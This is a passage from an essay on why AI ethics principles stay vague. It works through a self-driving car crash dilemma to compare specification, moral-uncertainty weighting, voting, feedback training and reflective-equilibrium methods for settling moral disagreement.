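Most documents on AI principles avoid this disagreement by not setting any numbers. They endorse safety, fairness, dignity and a few other values, but leave others to work out what these values require when they conflict. Germany's code for automated driving is unusual because it explicitly rules out some choices.

Specifying a value means turning it into a rule about who should do what, and in which circumstances. For example, "cars should be safe" names a value, which is partly specified by a rule that a car must stay more than three seconds away from anyone with the right of way.

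### What the surveys counted

The best-known survey of these documents, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), found 84 sets of principles or guidelines, 88 per cent of which had appeared after 2016. Companies wrote 19 of them and government agencies 18. Others came from universities, charities, professional bodies, a federation of trade unions and a political party. The researchers grouped the ethical terms in the documents under eleven values. The table shows the seven most common.

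| Value | Documents (of 84) | Some of the things the documents mean by it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Publishing source code, explaining decisions, disclosing investments in AI |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Removing bias, respecting diversity, letting people appeal |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Preventing bodily harm, discrimination or loss of privacy |
| Responsibility | 60 | Settling legal liability, acting with integrity, reporting wrongdoing |
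| Privacy | 47 | Protecting data, securing data, upholding a right |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | Benefiting customers, everyone, humanity or all sentient creatures |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Free expression, consent, freedom from surveillance |

Of the 84 documents, 28 mention trust, 14 sustainability, 13 dignity and 6 solidarity. No value appears in all 84. The German court based much of its ruling about hijacked aircraft on dignity, but the 13 documents that mention it don't define it.

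Jobin and colleagues conclude that the documents are converging on five values but differ on what the values mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to put them into practice. It is also unclear which value should take priority when they conflict. Some documents prohibit AI from ever causing foreseeable harm, while others allow that some damage may be unavoidable and call for developers to assess and reduce the risk. In the three-option crash example, the first rule would forbid every manoeuvre, while the second might allow any of them.

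The convergence may also partly reflect how the researchers grouped the terms. They treated "security", "precaution", "prevention" and "harm" as signs of the same value, so a document about hackers and one about robots that injure workers could both count as support for non-maleficence.

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise with 200 documents from 37 countries and found at least 17 recurring principles. Its starting list treated doing good and avoiding harm as one principle and reliability as another. The larger sample confirms that the documents share a vocabulary, but the number of principles depends on who sorts them.

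Jessica Fjeld and colleagues surveyed 36 documents and found that 97 per cent mentioned privacy. In one example from the survey, a Chinese white paper of 2018 allows AI to gather more information about people than they have consented to share, while an Indian discussion paper of the same year calls for the public to learn enough about AI to give meaningful consent. Anyone counting mentions would record both as supporting privacy.

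### Three older texts

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California. The meeting produced the 23 Asilomar principles, one of which is that AI should be "compatible with ideals of human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity". The principles don't specify what a designer should do when one person's rights conflict with another's.

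The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. They require that AI systems do not pose "unreasonable safety and/or security risks". Which risks this rules out depends on the meaning of "unreasonable", which the principles do not define.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in November 2021, is longer and in places much more definite. It rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. It also concedes that its values may conflict in practice and calls for a "contextual assessment" when they do, but it doesn't give the assessor an order of priority.

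### The three-option example under the OECD and UNESCO texts

Both texts rule out some ways of programming the car. The OECD lists non-discrimination and equality among the values that developers must respect, and UNESCO affirms the equal worth of every person regardless of age, gender or social origin. A planner that spared executives at the expense of homeless people would violate both. A planner that valued the cyclist's life more because she was 20 would probably violate them too. A manufacturer that hid its crash rule would also struggle to comply with the sections on transparency.

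The OECD's test of "unreasonable" risk does not help a regulator choose between braking, swerving and hitting the barrier. Suppose a fleet met this emergency once every hundred million miles and caused no other deaths. Over that distance, it would cause 0.62 deaths if its cars braked, 0.55 if they hit the barrier and 0.52 if they swerved. All three figures are roughly half the American death rate of 1.19, so a regulator could call any of the rules reasonable.

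UNESCO's text seems more demanding. It states that no human being should be "harmed or subordinated" at any stage in the life of an AI system, which no manoeuvre in the example can guarantee. It also says that, as a rule, life-and-death decisions "should not be ceded to AI systems", and that a human should make the final determination. Read literally, this would require a person to choose the manoeuvre, but no passenger could take over in time.

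A manufacturer could reply that people did make the decision when they wrote the rule. On that reading, UNESCO's requirement permits any of the three manoeuvres as long as a person chose the rule. It still rules out the common practice of training a planner on general driving data without anybody deciding how it should behave in a dilemma. The requirement is useful, but it restricts only how people make the choice.

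### Two texts from autumn 2026

Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories include France, Japan, the United Kingdom, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, so it doesn't apply to crash software, but it is a good recent example of how governments and companies write AI principles documents.

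The Paris Call is clearer than the Asilomar principles about who should do what. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, including during training. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. But the Call sets no deadlines and no level of risk at which a developer must shut a model down. The French group CeSIA complained that it lacks means of enforcement, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

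OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, goes much further. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on 29 October 2026 that the company had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that determines which instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that firm limits apply only where people need protection.

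Some of the rules are specific enough to test. For example, the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise.

The chain of command ranks the people who give instructions but not the five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the values are "frequently in conflict". He complains that in many of the new examples several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. People who give no instructions have no place in the chain. If a similar document governed a car, the cyclist's safety would depend on the firm limits and on how the car interpreted "minimise harm", which it could take to mean swerving into her.

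### Why the drafters stop there

The simplest explanation is that the signatories disagree. If so, a text should be vaguest where its authors were divided, and a text with a single author should be more definite. The German Ethics Commission fits this explanation well. Its members agreed to flatly prohibit distinctions by age or gender, but they disagreed about sacrificing one person to save several and hedged their sentence on it. The Model Spec fits only in part. It is more definite than the texts with many signatories, but it still leaves conflicts between values to the model's judgment, even though OpenAI had no co-signatory to satisfy.

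The breadth of these documents is another possible cause, though it doesn't seem to explain why they say so little about crash dilemmas. The OECD's principles have to cover both cars and software that approves loans, and a rule about leaving a traffic lane is no use to a bank. Documents that deal only with cars are more specific about ordinary driving, down to a formula for how a car must respond when a slower vehicle cuts in, but they give little more guidance on crash dilemmas than the general ones do. The European Commission's expert group on automated vehicles declined to give a solution for every dilemma, and Germany's statute does not specify whether two lives outweigh one.

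Drafters may also leave values unspecified because they expect technology to change, but this is probably not their main reason. The OECD did have to revise its principles after only five years, partly because of generative AI, and OpenAI gives the related reason that models need to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. But drafters tend to specify technical details, which can become outdated, and leave open moral questions that new technology won't change. For example, the UN's lane-keeping regulation contains a braking rate, which better brakes could make obsolete, while the documents don't say whether a car may endanger one person to protect two.

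Principles documents also omit detail because they leave it to regulations. The Paris signatories, for example, commit themselves to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This is often sensible, and we can check whether the regulations supply the detail. They do for preventing crashes. For dilemmas, the EU regulation leaves manufacturers to choose the weights in a planner, and Geisslinger and colleagues would leave that choice to a social consensus, which returns the question to the public unanswered.

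### The charge of ethics washing

A less charitable explanation is that vague principles suit the organisations they would bind. Critics call it ethics washing when a company publishes ethical commitments to look responsible without accepting rules that would restrict it. Jobin and colleagues mention the suspicion that companies use non-binding guidelines to avoid regulation altogether.

The best evidence would be a draft that became vaguer because the parties it would have restricted objected. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger described such a case in 2019. As a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, he worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and social scoring by the state. According to Metzinger, members from industry insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and the published guidelines use "critical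 concerns" instead. This is one participant's account, but the change in wording is documented.

Companies can also withdraw a specific promise when it becomes inconvenient. In 2018 Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. It removed the list in February 2025 and kept more general commitments. Google's leaders cited global competition over AI, so the case also somewhat supports the idea that drafters avoid detail because circumstances change.

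The texts themselves contain smaller signs. Jobin and colleagues found that companies' documents refer to discrimination, usually the term with legal consequences, much less often than to fairness and bias. In the Paris Call, the signatories as a group commit to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". In the paragraph on developers, this becomes support for outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", which a company could honour without changing what it does.

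Self-interest can't be the whole explanation. Amnesty International and a global federation of trade unions have no AI products to protect, but their documents in the 2019 sample use many of the same broad terms. Self-interest also doesn't explain very well why the documents don't address dilemmas. Manufacturers have some reason to want a clear legal rule about whom to hit, because it would protect them from lawsuits.

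### Contested concepts

The last explanation is that drafters have no agreed meaning of fairness, harm or dignity to write down. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called some concepts "essentially contested", because people who use them properly will go on disagreeing about what they involve. Evidence for this would be disagreement that persists among well-informed people with plenty of time and nothing to gain, and philosophers have argued about trolley cases under those conditions for half a century.

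Natural definitions of fairness can also conflict with each other. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved this for software that scores people by risk, such as the risk of committing another crime. Under one definition, a given score should mean the same risk in every group. Under another, people who turn out to be harmless should receive the same average score in every group, and so should people who turn out to be dangerous. A score can meet both conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the outcome is equally common in every group. A document that requires "fairness" without choosing between these definitions therefore requires something that is usually impossible.

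The three-option example contains a similar conflict between two reasonable ideas of fairness. Counting everyone's risk equally and adding it up favours swerving, while making people's risks as equal as possible favours braking.

Legislatures can write rules about contested concepts, as they do when they define "adult" and "death" although people disagree about when adulthood begins and life ends. But drafters who define a term have to take a side, which makes it harder to get many signatures. That difficulty and disagreement among signatories seem to explain the silence about dilemmas better than the other reasons do. Self-interest seems to better explain the weak language about outside testing and enforcement.

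### In defence of agreeing on words

A vague agreement may be better than none. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1995 that societies depend on incompletely theorised agreements, in which people accept a wording or an outcome but disagree about the reasons for it or what else it implies. Two judges can agree that a dismissed worker should win her case even if one cares about economic efficiency and the other about rights. The philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that participants in the work behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights said they agreed on the rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

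Sunstein mainly defended agreement on particular outcomes, but he recognised that people can also agree on a general principle and disagree about cases, as when everyone opposes murder but not everyone thinks abortion is murder. He considered such agreements incompletely specified and pointed out that they often make constitutions possible. AI principles are mostly agreements of this kind. But courts decide what "equal protection" means in a constitution when people disagree about it, and the OECD and UNESCO texts have no court to settle such disagreements.

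Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement to AI policy. They worried about a split between researchers who focus on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who focus on the long-term dangers of much more capable AI. They proposed that the two camps cooperate on policies, such as limits on military AI, that each could support for its own reasons. They considered this kind of agreement appropriate when the underlying dispute looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent.

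Stix and Maas regard an agreement that leaves underlying disagreements unresolved as a stopgap, because it may end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Nobody can be sure when it will break down, since the parties have not explored where their views diverge. If they agree only that developers "should ensure responsible AI development", the agreement hides their dispute without producing any action, which Stix and Maas call a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario". Their argument therefore supports agreement on concrete policies and counts against most of the documents in the surveys.

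Such a concrete agreement may be possible for cars. Leben's maximin algorithm brakes in the three-option example. Someone who believes in a strong right to be left alone would also brake, to keep the car out of the cyclist's lane. A utilitarian could accept braking as a default if sensor errors make swerving look safer than it is. Supporters of all three approaches could accept a rule that cars brake unless another path is clearly much safer. The agreement would be fragile in the way Stix and Maas describe, since the utilitarian would want to drop the rule once the sensors improved.

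### Overlapping consensus

John Rawls proposed a more ambitious idea, an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which each side keeps only while it is too weak to win. Stix and Maas note that other writers have proposed overlapping consensus as a basis for global cooperation on AI across cultures.

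Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus gives supporters of vague AI principles little help, because the principles he had in mind were specific. His theory puts basic liberties ahead of economic gains and allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. An overlapping consensus on self-driving cars would require people to agree, for their own reasons, on something equally specific. Bans on distinguishing people by sex or social status come close. A religious believer can support them out of a belief that God values everyone equally, a utilitarian can support them because a year of happiness is worth the same whoever has it, and most people in surveys support them. No such consensus exists on whether the number of victims should decide where a car steers.

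A vague text can still be useful if people later make it specific. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights had no legal force when it was adopted in 1948, but governments turned it into two binding treaties in 1966, and courts have since decided thousands of cases about similar rights. The treaties came into force in 1976, 28 years after the Declaration. Automated cars are already on the road, so engineers have to give their planning software some rule before AI principles are made specific.

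### The critics

In 2019 the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt warned against celebrating a consensus on principles that "hide deep political and normative disagreement". Many AI principles resemble the four principles of medical ethics, which are respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Mittelstadt argued that these work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks:

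- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put it first, while developers also answer to shareholders.
- Medicine has a long professional history that tells doctors what good practice is.
- Hospitals have tested methods for turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees.
- Courts and professional bodies can punish doctors who break the rules.

The comparison is convincing for AI in general. Cars are a partial exception, because authorities must approve certain systems before sale and victims can sue. But cars also lack the third condition, an established method for translating "respect human dignity" into a weight in a cost function.

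Jess Whittlestone and colleagues argued in the same year that writers of principles should concentrate on the tensions between them. For instance, using an algorithm to make more accurate decisions may conflict with treating people equally. In a report for the Nuffield Foundation, they distinguished three kinds of dilemma. In a true dilemma, two values conflict whatever we do. A dilemma in practice exists only because of present technology or limited resources. In a false dilemma, people have overlooked a third option. For cars, better sensors remove many conflicts between speed and safety, so money can solve them. But once an emergency has begun, only a moral decision can settle the choice between the cyclist and the pedestrians.

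Luke Munn went further in 2022 and called AI ethics useless. He argued that its principles are meaningless because people dispute their content, isolated because the industry and the training of its workers largely ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace* quotes Thilo Hagendorff's similar complaint that AI ethics "lacks mechanisms to reinforce its own normative claims".

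In a 2018 experiment, Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave eleven ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They asked some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computing. This made no observable difference to the participants' answers. A brief look at a code is a weak test of what years of training could do, but the result suggests that publishing a code is not enough to change how developers make decisions.

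"Useless" is still too strong. UNESCO's text rules out social scoring, and critics can cite its requirement of human determination when nobody at a company has decided how its cars should behave in a dilemma. But Munn's first charge is right about the dilemmas themselves, because two manufacturers with opposite crash rules could both endorse every document discussed here.

### How specification works

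In a 1990 article, the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed making a principle more precise until it is clear what to do in a given case. People usually think we apply a principle either by deducing the answer from it or by weighing it against other principles. Deduction fails when two principles conflict, and Richardson objected that weighing often amounts to an intuition that nobody can give reasons for.

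In his account, a new norm specifies an old one if it meets two main conditions. First, any action that fully satisfies the new norm must also satisfy the old one. Second, the new norm must add relevant clauses about what to do, when, how, by whom or to whom. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who developed the four principles of medical ethics, use the example of respecting patients' autonomy. One specification is to respect the autonomy of competent patients by following their advance directives after they become incompetent. A doctor who does this still respects autonomy, but now knows how to do so when a patient can no longer decide.

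These conditions don't select a single answer, because a value can have many conflicting specifications. Richardson says we should prefer the one that, on reflection, coheres best with everything else we accept. That test will help someone who is undecided, but it won't settle a dispute between a utilitarian and a defender of rights, since they may each have a coherent set of beliefs.

### From "fairness" to a rule for the planner

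The table starts with "the car should be fair" and adds one clause at a time until a planner could follow the rule. Each clause involves a moral choice. The last column shows which manoeuvres remain in the three-option example.

| Clause added | Moral choice | Manoeuvres left |
|---|---|---|
| … to everyone on or near the road, including its occupant | Whether the customer has a special claim | All three |
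| … ignoring age, sex, status and other personal traits | Which facts about people may count | All three |
| … in the probability of death each person faces in this emergency | Whether to count injuries or years of life, and whether to add up a person's risk over many journeys | All three |
| … never leaving its lane if this adds more than 0.05 to the risk of anyone outside the car | Whether the present lane has a special status, whom the limit protects and how high it is | Brake, barrier |
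| … and otherwise taking the path with the lowest total risk, counting everyone's equally | Whether numbers count, and whether people who cause the danger count in full | Barrier |

The first three clauses don't rule out any manoeuvre. The OECD and UNESCO texts stop at roughly the second clause, so they leave the example unresolved. A company could satisfy both texts, publish its first three clauses and truthfully say that its cars treat everyone fairly, without revealing anything about whom they would hit.

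The fourth clause rules out the swerve, which would add 0.48 to the cyclist's risk compared with braking in lane. This comparison makes the car's present course the baseline for every path, which a consequentialist would reject. Without the clause, the car would swerve. The 0.05 limit is arbitrary, but any limit below 0.48 gives the same result here.

The words "outside the car" matter more. Without them, the limit would protect everyone and also rule out the barrier, which adds 0.53 to the occupant's risk. The car would then have to brake, which would move the danger from the occupant to the pedestrians. Kauppinen would want to keep the words because the occupant chose to travel by car. A manufacturer would probably want to remove them, and could argue just as sincerely that fairness means protecting everyone.

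The last clause selects the barrier (0.55) over braking (0.62), but the margin is small enough that a further moral choice or a modest error in the estimates could reverse the result. If the rule reduced the weight of the pedestrians' risk by more than about 12 per cent because they are crossing against the signal, the car would brake. Braking would also be the safer choice if each pedestrian's true risk under braking were 0.26 instead of 0.30, so the rule has to specify whether the planner should use its best estimate or a cautious one.

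All these versions specify fairness in Richardson's sense, and people who chose different ones could keep signing the same declarations. Writing the clauses out lets others challenge them. A legislator can ask why the limit protects only people outside the car. That question is much harder to ask about the planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built, where a small change in one weight can also send the occupant into the barrier.

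## Who should settle the question when people disagree

Writing a rule out clause by clause shows people what they disagree about, but somebody still has to decide, for example, whether a limit on added risk should protect the car's occupant. Himmelreich, who wanted philosophers to study mundane traffic, also objected in 2018 that trolley cases call for "an individual choice when what we in fact face is a social choice". No moral principle has everyone's agreement, so he doubted that a rule based on one could win the broad acceptance that a successful crash rule needs. He wanted a compromise between people's values.

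Keeling agrees that a crash rule needs broad acceptance, but he doesn't think this makes moral argument irrelevant. Nearly everybody accepts laws against theft and murder, which rest partly on moral arguments. He adds that acceptance may be necessary but not sufficient. Social choice theory studies ways of combining individual preferences into a collective decision, so under that approach people's preferences alone determine the rule. If most people preferred an immoral rule, that approach would lead to it, even though there would be a moral reason to reject it.

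The reply shows that a popular rule can be wrong. But it doesn't refute Himmelreich's point about authority, because a company could find the correct principle and still have no right to impose it on a cyclist who disagrees.

*Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) describes three ways designers can respond to moral disagreement. They can apply one moral theory anyway, look for a fair compromise, or treat people's conflicting opinions as evidence about what is right.

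### Weighting theories by their credibility

Designers who treat disagreement as evidence will be unsure which theory is true. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim, in a 2017 chapter on automated vehicles, are among those who favour building this moral uncertainty into the decision. The most popular method is called maximising expected choiceworthiness:

1. Give each credible moral theory a probability of being true.
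2. Work out how good or bad each manoeuvre would be if that theory were true.
3. Multiply these values by the probabilities, add them up and choose the manoeuvre with the best total.

Robinson illustrates the method with two friends who might have a duty to give their holiday money to charity. If the duty exists, ignoring it would be very bad, and if it doesn't, giving the money away would be only mildly bad. Even if the duty is as likely to exist as not, they should give the money away to be safe.

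Suppose the designers in the three-option example give harm minimisation a probability of 60 per cent and a "lane theory" 40 per cent. The lane theory counts only deaths the car causes by leaving its lane. Harm minimisation assigns moral penalties of 0.62 to braking, 0.52 to swerving and 0.55 to the barrier. The lane theory assigns 0 to braking and the same penalties to the other two.

We can't add these costs until we know how bad a death is on one theory compared with the other. Let *k* be the number of deaths under harm minimisation that are as bad as one death caused by leaving the lane under the lane theory. The expected cost of a manoeuvre is then

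0.6 × (all expected deaths) + 0.4 × *k* × (expected deaths from leaving the lane)

| *k* | Brake | Swerve | Barrier | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.35 | Swerve |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.55 | Brake |
| 10 | 0.37 | 2.39 | 2.53 | Brake |

The choice changes when *k* is about 0.29, and we can't work out *k* from either theory. If the lane theory forbids such killings absolutely, *k* is infinite, and the car must brake even if the designers think the theory has only a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

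One proposal puts the theories on an equal footing by giving the best available option a score of 1 on each theory and the worst a score of 0. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objects that the ranking of two actions then depends on which other actions are available. In the three-option example, with equal scales and the same probabilities, swerving scores 0.62, the barrier 0.42 and braking 0.40, so the car swerves. Adding a fourth manoeuvre that nobody would choose, steering into a crowd and killing three people for certain, raises braking to 0.98 and swerving to 0.93. The car then brakes, although nothing about either manoeuvre has changed.

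Designers could avoid comparing scales by following the theory they find most probable, or by choosing the option most likely to be right. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that, over a series of choices, such rules can lead to a worse result according to every theory the designers take seriously. Suppose there are three equally probable theories and three proposed changes to a car's software. Each change is a slight improvement according to two of the theories and a disaster according to the third, which is a different theory for each change. Each change is probably right, so the designers make all three, and the resulting software is worse than the original according to every theory.

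The philosopher Christian Tarsney partly solves this problem by arguing that theories can sometimes share enough principles to give them a common scale. Suppose the designers are choosing between a theory that counts all deaths equally and one that counts deaths from leaving the lane 1.5 times. Both measure an ordinary death in the same unit, so the designers don't need *k*. The car should swerve if they give the first theory a probability above about 62 per cent, and brake otherwise. This approach helps when people disagree about how much a consideration matters, but it helps less when a utilitarian disagrees with someone who thinks that rights can't be outweighed by the number of lives saved.

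Someone must also decide whose probabilities the car should use. Two careful engineers could assign different probabilities, and the cyclist's safety would depend on which of them worked for the manufacturer.

### Voting on dilemmas

A vote would take the decision away from the engineers. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that lets a car hold something like an election before it crashes. They used 18,254,285 choices that 1,303,778 people had made in the Moral Machine, and proceeded in four steps:

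1. Collect each voter's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Learn a set of weights for each voter, showing how much the victims' number, age, sex and other features matter to that person.
3. Combine everyone's weights into one set by averaging them.
4. In an emergency, use the combined weights to predict how the voters would rank the available outcomes, and choose the winner.

The researchers proved that the last step can be very quick. Under their statistical model, most common voting rules choose the same winner, the outcome with the highest average score, so the car has to calculate only one score for each manoeuvre. Adding the crowd of three to the example wouldn't change how swerving compares with braking, because each option's score doesn't depend on the other options.

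The system can still reproduce the voters' prejudices, including the preference for executives over homeless people. It may also treat minorities unfairly even when the majority isn't prejudiced. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied a simplified population made up of a majority and a minority, with everyone in each group agreeing. Their model implies that a minority of 30 per cent wins less than 30 per cent of the disputed cases, and that its share falls as the groups disagree more often. It wins about 26 per cent if the groups disagree about half of all dilemmas, and about 13 per cent if they disagree about five in six.

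These figures assume that everybody answers honestly. If people exaggerate to pull the average their way, the majority can always exaggerate enough to make the average match what it really wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever this exaggeration reaches a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. Real groups are less uniform and less calculating than the proof assumes, but people who cycle every day are a minority in many places, and they have the most to lose from a rule about swerving towards bicycles.

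Other ways of combining votes also have problems. If the system takes the median of each weight instead of the average, the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Drawing one voter at random and following that person's preferences gives a minority its proportionate share and removes any reason to lie. Like the weighted lottery for patients, this is fair in one sense, but critics think it leaves too much to chance.

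Researchers have continued to develop the voting approach. Feffer and colleagues list later studies that put the same questions to Swiss car customers, helped a non-profit's volunteers design an algorithm and sought people's preferences about triage for COVID-19. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) develops the theory for intended uses that include failing brakes and kidney exchanges. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Rachel Freedman and colleagues asked 289 people which patients should come first, but used the answers only to break ties between plans that matched the same number of patients. This gives public opinion a more modest role, so a popular prejudice can't reduce the number of transplants.

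German law and EU rules would both forbid using the original system in a driverless car, because it weights people by age and sex. Designers could remove those features, and Noothigattu and colleagues intended the vote only for cases that the law leaves open. But then someone other than the voters decides what they may vote on.

### Training a car on human feedback

Developers can also train software directly on people's reactions, as they do with chatbots. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this with a program that takes over when braking can't prevent a collision. The program can stay on course or swerve left or right.

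The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and worked out two "correct" answers for each. The utilitarian answer was the manoeuvre that hit the fewest pedestrians, which was swerving left in 100 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40. The "Kantian" answer was always to stay on course. Separately, two people from a college population who had never studied ethical theory compared pairs of manoeuvres and chose the more ethical one. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict these judgments from the difference between two manoeuvres' scores:

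P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

The driving program then practised for two million steps, with the reward model supplying 70 per cent of its reward and basic safety rules the rest. Under the utilitarian scheme, it answered only 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios correctly. When the researchers removed the human feedback and rewarded the program directly, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. The Kantian version reliably learned to stay on course, but a program that ignored the road could do the same, and the researchers treat this result only as a check that the training worked.

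Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to swerving into someone, and that the program faithfully learned "human ethics as humans practice it". Their results make this doubtful. The program trained on feedback swerved right but never left, which a dislike of swerving can't explain. A caption in the paper attributes this to the reward model fitting "human preference noise", which seems more likely with only two raters. The researchers also warn against generalising from such a small group.

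The experiment measured how well a program learned answers that the researchers had already chosen, so it gives no evidence about whether utilitarianism or Kantian ethics is true. A simple rule is easier to learn whether or not it is right. The answers also represent the theories poorly. A utilitarian would count injured passengers as well as pedestrians, and Kant's ban on treating people merely as means doesn't imply that a car must always stay on course.

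If a legislature required cars to minimise casualties and a manufacturer trained them on human ratings, the raters could unintentionally change the rule the cars follow. An inspector would have to test the finished software, because the manufacturer's stated aim wouldn't reveal the change.

### Collective reflective equilibrium

Votes and ratings use people's answers as they stand. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) would use these answers only as a starting point. They adapt Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their general principles and judgments about cases until the two fit together.

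The collective version begins with large surveys of public opinion. Researchers then "launder" the results by discarding answers that depend on wording, passing moods or an unrepresentative sample. Next, citizens' juries and policymakers compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories and give more weight to those that more theories support. They should reject any preference that is wrong under most reasonable theories, however popular it is. The result is a proposal for the ordinary democratic process.

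Savulescu and his co-authors want to avoid following public opinion directly, which would allow a majority to exploit minorities, but also to avoid ignoring it, which would leave policy to the intuitions of a few philosophers. Like the public, philosophers disagree and are influenced by how a question is worded.

Savulescu and colleagues test the method on the Moral Machine's results, using utilitarianism, contractualism and a Kantian theory. All three theories reject favouring women over men, so they exclude that preference. Utilitarianism and contractualism support saving the larger group, as does the public. In another study, 107 of 109 participants preferred saving five people to tossing a coin to decide whether to save the five or one other person. Savulescu and colleagues therefore think there is a strong case for letting this preference shape policy. The case for considering age is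 less clear, and they suggest that only large differences might count. For example, a car might save a child of 10 instead of a person of 80, but choose at random between people of 10 and 20.

The agreement on numbers depends on the version of contractualism used. The version that produces this agreement assumes that people behind a veil of ignorance would want the best overall chance of survival, which is close to Harsanyi's view. Leben's version protects the person with the worst prospects, so in the three-option example it requires braking, while utilitarianism requires swerving. Counting how many theories support a policy is therefore less objective than it sounds, because someone has to choose which theories to include.

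The laundering of players' preferences was also rather light. Savulescu and colleagues want participants to understand the issues and have plenty of time to reflect, and a citizens' jury meets those conditions much better than an online game does. Their best evidence that the preferences are robust is that players' choices barely varied with age, sex or politics, but a bias that everyone shares would produce the same pattern.

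The method is weakest when only some theories support a popular preference. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no recipe for such cases. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, a later paper by Savulescu, concedes that it is still unclear when to modify the theory and when to modify the intuition.

### Human rights as a tie-breaker

Paulo and Kirchmair try to fill this gap in their 2025 book by using human rights as a tie-breaker. For example, the surveys disagree on whether age should matter, and so do the theories, since utilitarians would usually favour the young and Kantians would ignore age. The right to equality, which in most jurisdictions includes a ban on age discrimination, breaks the tie in favour of ignoring age. Paulo and Kirchmair chose human rights because these reflect a long-established international agreement on fundamental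 values.

Hölzer welcomes the proposal but raises several difficulties. Paulo and Kirchmair hold that a policy has more support the more it reflects public preferences and the better it fits moral theories, but they don't explain how to balance the two. Human rights may also add no new moral reason. If Kantians object to age discrimination because people have equal dignity, a right based on equal dignity may count the same objection twice. A right can also rule out some policies without determining which of the rest to choose. Hölzer would also extend the laundering to technology, so that surveys leave out facts a car can't detect.

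The last of these difficulties with rights is the most serious for crash dilemmas. Kirchmair himself thinks the European right to life neither requires nor forbids saving the larger group. In the three-option example, the pedestrians, the cyclist and the occupant all have that right, so it can't break the tie between them. The tie-breaker works for age because governments have already agreed on a fairly specific rule against discrimination.

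### The argument from public authority

Someone also has to choose which of these procedures to use. A utilitarian might prefer to calculate and a democrat to vote. Designers could, as Robinson points out, respond to this second disagreement with another compromise or another set of probabilities, but they have to stop at some point. She proposes minimising moral risk, meaning the chance of acting wrongly and how bad the wrong would be, but accepts that this doesn't clearly favour any one procedure.

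In 1797 Immanuel Kant gave a reason to stop at the law:

1. People are morally equal, so nobody has a natural right to rule anyone else.
2. Reason alone doesn't settle exactly where one person's rights end and another's begin, so even honest people will disagree.
3. If one of them enforces their own opinion, they make the others subject to their private will.
4. A public authority can settle the dispute without this wrong, because it acts in everyone's name under laws to which everyone could consent.
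5. So in disputed cases people ought to follow its laws, even if they think it has judged wrongly.

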